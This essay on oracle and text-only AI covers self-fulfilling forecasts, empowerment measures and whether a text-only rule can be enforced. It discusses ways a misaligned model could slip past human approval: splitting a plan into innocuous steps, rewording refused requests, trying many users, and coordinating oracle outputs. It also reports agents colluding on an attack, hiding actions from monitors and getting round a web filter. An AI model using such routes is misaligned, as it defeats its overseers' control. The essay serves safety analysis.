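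That error comes with the design. Heitzig objects that the forecast assumes nobody reads it, which becomes false as soon as somebody does, so it describes the wrong world. How much this matters depends on the use. Residents deciding whether to evacuate need to know how many people would die if everyone stayed, so a forecast that assumes no warning is what they want. But an investor deciding what to pay for shares needs to know the profit after the forecast comes out.

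The design is also slow and expensive to train. If it hides 1% of answers, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones. They also have to find out what happened in every hidden case. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, someone still has to test the treatment.

If an oracle's answer is hidden, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes think that people probably would ask again, perhaps in different words. They also describe a case in which two companies each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden but people will read the other's.

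Suppose the profit rule applies and, when one forecast is hidden, the public reacts to the other in the usual way. Each oracle then predicts 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, and the two predictions are consistent only if both are 10.5. The pair would publish the self-consistent forecast that their design was meant to avoid.

### Several rules that fit the same history

Most forecasting systems learn from historical records, in which their own forecasts never affected the outcome. Suppose an oracle learns from 10,000 past company profits that nobody had publicly forecast. It could learn to predict what the profit would be if nobody read the forecast, or what it would be after people read it. Both rules fit the records equally well, but once the oracle is in use, the first predicts a profit of 6 and the second predicts 10.5.

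The training data don't determine which rule the system learns, a problem called underspecification. More records of the same kind wouldn't settle it, and neither would a test on old records the developers had held back. The data also fit a third rule, which is to choose whichever forecast will score best. In the historical cases that was always the honest forecast, but in the bank example it is the forecast that a run is certain.

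Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect a system to learn honest reporting rather than the third rule. Both require the system to estimate probabilities, but choosing the best score takes further calculation that brought no benefit in training. This is a reasonable argument about which rule is simpler, but a particular system could still learn the more complex one. Hudson points out that score-seeking could also arise in other ways, for example if a model learns to search through possible answers for the best score, or if competition favours companies whose systems have the best records.

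Rubi and Johannes propose a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own answer when choosing it. If the oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, it has only one best forecast and no incentive to push events either way. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. In its simplest form, such an oracle would also forecast 6 for the company, and the forecast would be wrong once people read it.

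Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training for a similar purpose, but a developer could still ask their Predictor what the profit will be if the system publishes a forecast of 6. The only right answer is 7.8, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. Heitzig notes that separate software must still choose which forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues want that software to follow rules that people have written in advance and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

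### Reporting a range

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values instead of one number. The oracle starts with the outcome that would occur if it reported nothing. It then adds every outcome that would follow if people acted on any part of the answer so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For the company, the answer is 6 to 10.5 if we require an unbroken range and assume that announcing a range never leads to a profit outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. This range includes both the profit if nobody reads a forecast and the profit if the self-consistent forecast is published.

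The result can be less satisfying when several forecasts are self-consistent. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once she heard it. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. The calculation starts at 40% and moves down, so its answer includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. A second version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast. Its answer, 10% to 90%, treats them equally but gives the founder very little information.

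People would have to choose between these versions in advance, and the published range would still influence the founder and her investors. The oracle would also need to know how people would react to answers it never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate this, since only the published answer has an observable result.

### Which questions are most affected

Publishing an answer hardly affects settled facts or mathematics. Telling a million people that 91 is 7 times 13 doesn't change its factors, and forecasting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking AI oracles questions like these, whose correct answers don't depend on whether people know them. The answers can still have other effects. If an oracle factors a number that protects a bank's data, the factors stay correct however many people read them, but the data are no longer safe.

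*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats all predictions about people as performative. In markets, a trusted forecast of rising prices makes people buy, which raises prices. In an election, a forecast of an easy win might persuade some of the leading candidate's supporters to stay at home. In economic policy, a central bank that sees a forecast of high inflation may raise interest rates and so prevent the inflation. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conflicts, where advice meant to help someone defend herself could enable her to attack first.

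It is unclear how large these effects would be for a real chatbot. The 0.6 in the profit rule is invented, and the experiments by Armstrong and O'Rourke and by Hudson used toy environments instead of language models advising real people. The number of readers probably matters a lot. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. One customer who asks a chatbot whether her bank is safe can at most withdraw her own savings, but a million customers who all get the same worrying answer could start a bank run, even if the chatbot can only output text.

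## How far restricting a model to text limits what it can bring about

A chatbot can't withdraw money, but its answer might lead people to start a bank run. It can affect the world only through what people do after reading its answers. The results it can bring about this way make up its effective action space. We need a more exact definition of this space to see how much a text-only restriction narrows it.

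### From texts to outcomes

Let t be a text the model could write, a something people might do after reading it, and o an outcome. If the text affects the outcome only through what people do, then:

P(o given t) = sum over all a of P(a given t) × P(o given a)

The sum covers every possible response, including doing nothing. Each text therefore leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. The effective action space is the set of distributions the model can produce by choosing a text. In a conversation, t stands for a way of replying to whatever the person writes.

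Suppose the keeper of a small museum asks a model whether to leave the dehumidifier on over the weekend. A painting has a 1% chance of damage if the dehumidifier stays on and a 20% chance if it's off. If the model recommends leaving it on, she does so 90% of the time, and the chance of damage is 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). If the model recommends turning it off, she does so 70% of the time, and the chance is 14.3% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1%). If no other text would influence her more, the model can only move the chance of damage between those two figures. A model that controlled the switch could choose 1% or 20%. In this example, restricting the model to text narrows the range from 19 percentage points to 11.4.

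If the keeper followed either recommendation 99% of the time, the model could reach 1.2% or 19.8%, which is almost what it could reach by controlling the switch itself.

The number of texts a model could write is a poor guide to this range. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different hundred-word answers, but most are gibberish and wouldn't change what the keeper had planned to do. Countless readable answers would all lead her to leave the machine on. For this question, all that matters about a text is how likely she is to leave the machine on after reading it.

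The count matters more for code, because changing one character can change what a computer does. If the keeper runs a script she can't read, the model can choose any result that a script could produce while still looking fine to her.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is one possible measure of this range. It is the most information that a system's actions can carry into later states of the world. For a text-only model the actions are texts, so:

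empowerment = max over p(t) of I(T; S)

T is the text, S is the later state, and I(T; S) is how much knowing the text reduces our uncertainty about the state. Empowerment is the highest value of I(T; S) over all the probabilities p(t) with which the model could choose its texts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that a system whose actions have no effect has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can choose perfectly among N states has log2 N bits.

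An agent that controls the dehumidifier's switch therefore has one bit. If the keeper follows either recommendation 90% of the time, a text-only model has about 0.53 bits. If she ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin, it has none. If she always does the opposite, it has one bit again, because recommending "off" keeps the machine on.

Empowerment doesn't measure how much the results matter. Choosing one of 1,024 wallpaper patterns counts as ten bits, while choosing whether a dam opens counts as one. The usual definition, given in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, also excludes influence that the system's own sensors can't register later. A chatbot that never learns what the keeper did would have no empowerment over her painting, even if its advice ruined the painting.

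*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) avoids this second problem by measuring influence on the underlying state of the environment. Its method, which works from records of agents' interactions in text, is the closest thing to a usable measurement. But it averages over the situations an agent encounters while behaving normally, so it measures the influence the agent exercised, which may be far less than it could have exercised. A model that deliberately limited its influence during the test would get a low score.

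Nobody can yet compute empowerment for a chatbot and its users. We would need the probability of every human response to every text, including texts nobody has written, but records of conversations normally end before the person acts. We would also have to decide which states of the world to count as different and how far ahead to look. Even with all the probabilities, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports, the calculation takes a notoriously large amount of computation, and researchers often use approximations. For now, we can only reason about which effects the restriction to text prevents and which it still allows.

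### What the restriction removes or slows

Sienicki and Sienicki trace the concern about AI accidents to a combination of properties: AI systems could work across many fields, communicate rapidly, use external tools, carry out long sequences of actions and be very widely used. Restricting a model to text removes the tools and slows communication and sequences of actions, but it doesn't reduce how many fields the model knows about or how many people use it.

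Restricting a model to text can slow work greatly when a person has to carry out each step. Suppose someone wants to test 10,000 settings for a greenhouse's heating software. An agent that tests one setting a second finishes in under three hours. A person who copies in each setting by hand, at two minutes each, needs about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. But she could ask the model for a script that tests all 10,000 and run it once, which would recover nearly all of the lost speed.

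Failure is also a bigger obstacle when a person has to make each attempt. An agent can fail 500 times overnight and report only the attempt that worked, but someone who has pasted in three scripts that crashed will probably give up or ask a colleague.

The delay before somebody acts on a model's text helps when the model makes an ordinary error. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "action amplification" for the way an agent's small misreading can alter data, change permissions or trigger an irreversible process. If the model can only write, the misreading has no such effect until somebody acts on it.

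Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that many copies of a model are easy to run and can start with identical memories. Whether the copies can work together depends on what connects them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Copies restricted to text would have to pass messages through their users, but a shared tendency could still make them all push people the same way.

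A text-only model also can't act without anyone seeing its output, though the reader may miss what is wrong with it. Agents can take actions that no one notices. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

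Finally, an agent can work for days on its own, but a chatbot can do nothing after the user closes the window unless she comes back. Letting a model remember earlier conversations weakens this limit. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a system may later treat stored content as established knowledge, so that one bad exchange influences many others.

### Thirty approvals or one

A model restricted to text can still bring about anything that people will do when asked, within their skill and means. That covers a lot, since people run scripts, sign contracts, order chemicals and dismiss employees. It also depends on who reads the text. A finance minister can do more with a model's advice on taxes than a student can.

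The protection from restricting a model to text depends partly on how many separate human decisions a plan requires. Suppose a plan needs 30 separate human acts, and each has an independent 95% chance of being approved. All 30 then happen only 21% of the time (0.95^30), or 74% of the time if the chance is 99%. But if one script can do all 30 things, the plan needs only one approval and succeeds 95% or 99% of the time, provided people approve the script as readily as they would a single act.

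The 21% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If 95% of people approve everything the model suggests and the other 5% approve nothing, each act has a 95% chance of approval, and so does the whole plan. If refusals instead overlap as little as possible, thirty acts with a 5% chance of refusal each are more than enough to stop the plan every time. So an approval rate of 95% per act is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95%. At 99% the range is narrower, from 70% to 99%, because thirty 1% chances of refusal can add up to 30% at most.

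Real approvals are probably correlated, especially if one person makes all of them. Someone who has carried out 20 suggestions without trouble has a reason to trust the next one. Giving the acts to different people should bring the figure closer to 21%, as long as each of them actually checks.

To prevent harm, a refusal also has to stop the plan. If the model can reword a refused request and send it again, with an independent 95% chance of success, each act goes ahead 99.75% of the time and all 30 go ahead 93% of the time. The plan ends at the first refusal if that refusal leads someone to investigate.

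A widely used model could also try the same plan with many people. If a user has only an 80% chance of approving each act, they complete all 30 about 0.12% of the time. Among 1,000 independent users, the chance that at least one completes them is still 71%. But nearly all the others would refuse at some point, giving the developer hundreds of chances to hear that something is wrong. The plan is therefore harder to stop if it can survive hundreds of failures than if a single complaint would expose it.

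A model with a misaligned aim might split a suspicious plan into harmless-looking parts. If people would approve the whole plan half the time, splitting it into 30 independent parts helps only if they approve each part more than 97.7% of the time, because 0.977^30 is about one half. That approval rate seems achievable for routine acts such as renaming a file. People who try to misuse models already use a similar tactic on them. Kasneci and Kasneci cite tests in which attackers spread a harmful request across several innocent-looking messages.

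### When the user reports back

People often run a command from a chatbot, copy the result back into the chat and ask what to do next. This gives a text-only model much of the feedback that an agent gets from its tools.

Suppose a website has stopped working because one of its 1,000 settings is wrong, and nothing suggests which one. If the model has to name the setting in a single answer, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With feedback from the user, it can find the setting in at most ten rounds, since 2^10 is 1,024. In each round, the user restores half of the remaining suspect settings to their old values and reports whether the site works. The model could also write out the whole procedure in advance, but it would have to plan for every possible result.

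Empowerment can be defined in a way that accounts for this difference. The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the system fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. A model that gives a single answer is acting open-loop, but in a conversation with a patient user it acts closed-loop, at a pace limited by how fast the user types.

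*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it can either pursue a goal by itself or access an environment such as files and databases. Pursuing a goal includes splitting it into steps, judging partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. None of this requires tools, and a chatbot can do much of it in text. A user who runs the chatbot's commands gives it access to the environment.

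Restricting a model to text still limits what it can do when a user repairs her website by pasting in ten commands it wrote, because she can read each command and decline to run it. An agent might have needed only her permission to start. If she had a 95% chance of approving each command, independently of the others, she would run all ten about 60% of the time. But if she is eager to get her website back, she may soon paste commands without reading them, and then her involvement only delays them.

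### Restricting the answers too

Developers can narrow the range further by limiting what the model may write. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a fixed list of answers that people have judged safe. If the list has 32 entries, the oracle can reach at most 32 outcome distributions per question, however capable it is. An ordinary chatbot has no comparable limit. The stakes can still be high with a short list, since people could rely on one of the 32 answers to decide whether to open a dam.

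Developers might draw up the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That length is hard to know, partly because it depends on what the reader already has. A program that seizes control of a power station might take thousands of characters to write out. But if an operator already has 1,024 numbered programs on her computer and one of them does this, a ten-bit answer is enough to identify it.

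The oracle's reward should also depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. If the question is which of ten shares will do best this week, Armstrong and O'Rourke would give a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and a value in between for the others, according to rank. When nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, as with the question of which research project to fund, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

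Combining short answers can defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose developers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 safe options, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Inspecting the halves separately won't reveal a dangerous combination, because each half also appears in 31 others that may be harmless.

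If nobody can score either half until both arrive, each oracle could supply its part of the dangerous message and gain from the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time. People would verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second.

A person can deliberately extract a forbidden text from an oracle that answers only yes or no. She asks it to choose a program that does what she wants, then asks whether the first bit is 1, whether the second bit is 1, and so on. A 10-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so 80,000 answers spell it out, provided they all refer to the same program. At five seconds per question, this would take about 111 hours. Limiting the length of each answer won't stop someone willing to spend that time, so developers would also have to cap the total number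 of answers or refuse questions of this kind.

### A rule that auditors could check

Such tight limits would rule out most of what people use chatbots for. A more practical proposal is to let a model write anything but do nothing else. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* argues for a rule that the most capable AI systems may only "output pixels onto a screen". Its main advantage is that outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance.

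The alternative Byrnes has in mind is a rule about how an agent behaves, such as a requirement to have low impact. Two auditors watching the same agent reorganise a warehouse could disagree about whether its impact was low enough, but they would agree much more easily on whether it controlled the forklifts.

Byrnes doesn't claim the rule would be easy to enforce worldwide or would remove every catastrophic risk. He assumes that developers have already built oracles that are honest and don't manipulate anyone. The rule would exempt robots and automated systems with narrow abilities, although he isn't sure where to draw that line. In 2022 he added a note that the essay contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

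One of his supporting arguments is weaker now. He hoped that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would involve a technical barrier, though probably not a high one. Developers routinely connect chat models to tools, so the barrier for today's systems is very low. This makes checking more important, because a system could be given tools within hours of passing an inspection.

Auditors also couldn't check this from the outside. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* points out that a plain oracle and an agentic one both just return a response to the person asking. Suppose two services both answer that an invoice has been paid. One read the bank statement that the user pasted in, while the other logged into her account. To tell them apart, an auditor would need access to the computers that run each model, including their network connections and logs.

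Even a developer inspecting its own systems can miss a flaw in their restrictions. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the address filtering and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. A complete ban on tools should be easier to verify than a filtered connection, because there is no filter for a model to find gaps in.

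OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. According to The Straits Times, it resumed training on 1 October but barred internet access. It had also loosened the pause that followed the Hugging Face attack by restoring a more limited way to run code and assessing workloads one by one. Help Net Security reports that the wider security work caused significant costs and delays to the company's research. A ban on tools can clearly work as an emergency measure inside one company, but these episodes also show that a developer soon has reasons to relax it.

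### An agent whose actions are text

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that an oracle differs in kind from an agent. They regard a chatbot that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are texts, though one with less control over events and less capacity to act. Their use of "agent" therefore includes systems that cannot run commands or send messages themselves. They argue that fundamental safety problems remain when the actions are only texts.

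They give the example of an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors. As with the charity and its two job programmes, the oracle has an incentive to make the world more predictable. If its goal extends beyond the current answer, it can also reduce its errors by steering users toward easier questions. This is another reason to reward each answer separately, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose.

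The two positions are compatible. Byrnes asks which rule people could enforce, and assumes the oracle is honest. Genewein and colleagues ask what an oracle might do while obeying such a rule, without assuming it is honest. An auditor could truthfully certify that a manipulative system had only displayed text. The certificate would still be useful because it would rule out harm through tools.

Another problem for both positions is that people gain by removing the human from the process. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that keeping people technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that in fields such as high-frequency trading the advantage comes from not waiting for them. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the cost and slowness of human oversight to push developers toward autonomous systems.

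### Users who connect the model to tools

Users feel the same pressure. A programmer who pastes 200 commands a day, at a minute each, spends three hours and 20 minutes on it. She can save nearly all of that time with a short program that sends each answer straight to her computer's command line and returns the result to the model. The developer's servers still receive and send text, but the text-only restriction no longer holds because software now reads the answers. She has replaced her separate approvals with a single decision to connect the model.

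A developer could make it harder for users to connect a text-only model to other programs by offering it only on a chat page, with no interface for other programs to use. It could also limit the number of messages per hour and look for accounts that reply within a second at any time of night. A determined user could still get around these measures, because a program can read a web page and type into it. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, it can't enforce any of these limits.

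So developers can still follow the rule in what they build, but users can undo it whenever they find it inconvenient. The rule would hold better if users had little reason to undo it. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a compromise in which the model can suggest any action, but software outside the model decides which actions may go ahead. Low-risk actions could run automatically. A person would have to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need an independent check.

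This gives up the text-only restriction but concentrates human attention where a mistake would do the most harm. In the plan with 30 actions, a user might have to confirm only the three that move money or delete records, and could spend ten times as long on each. It also brings back the difficulty Byrnes hoped to avoid, since somebody has to decide which actions count as low-risk, and a model with a misaligned aim would do best to pursue it through those actions.
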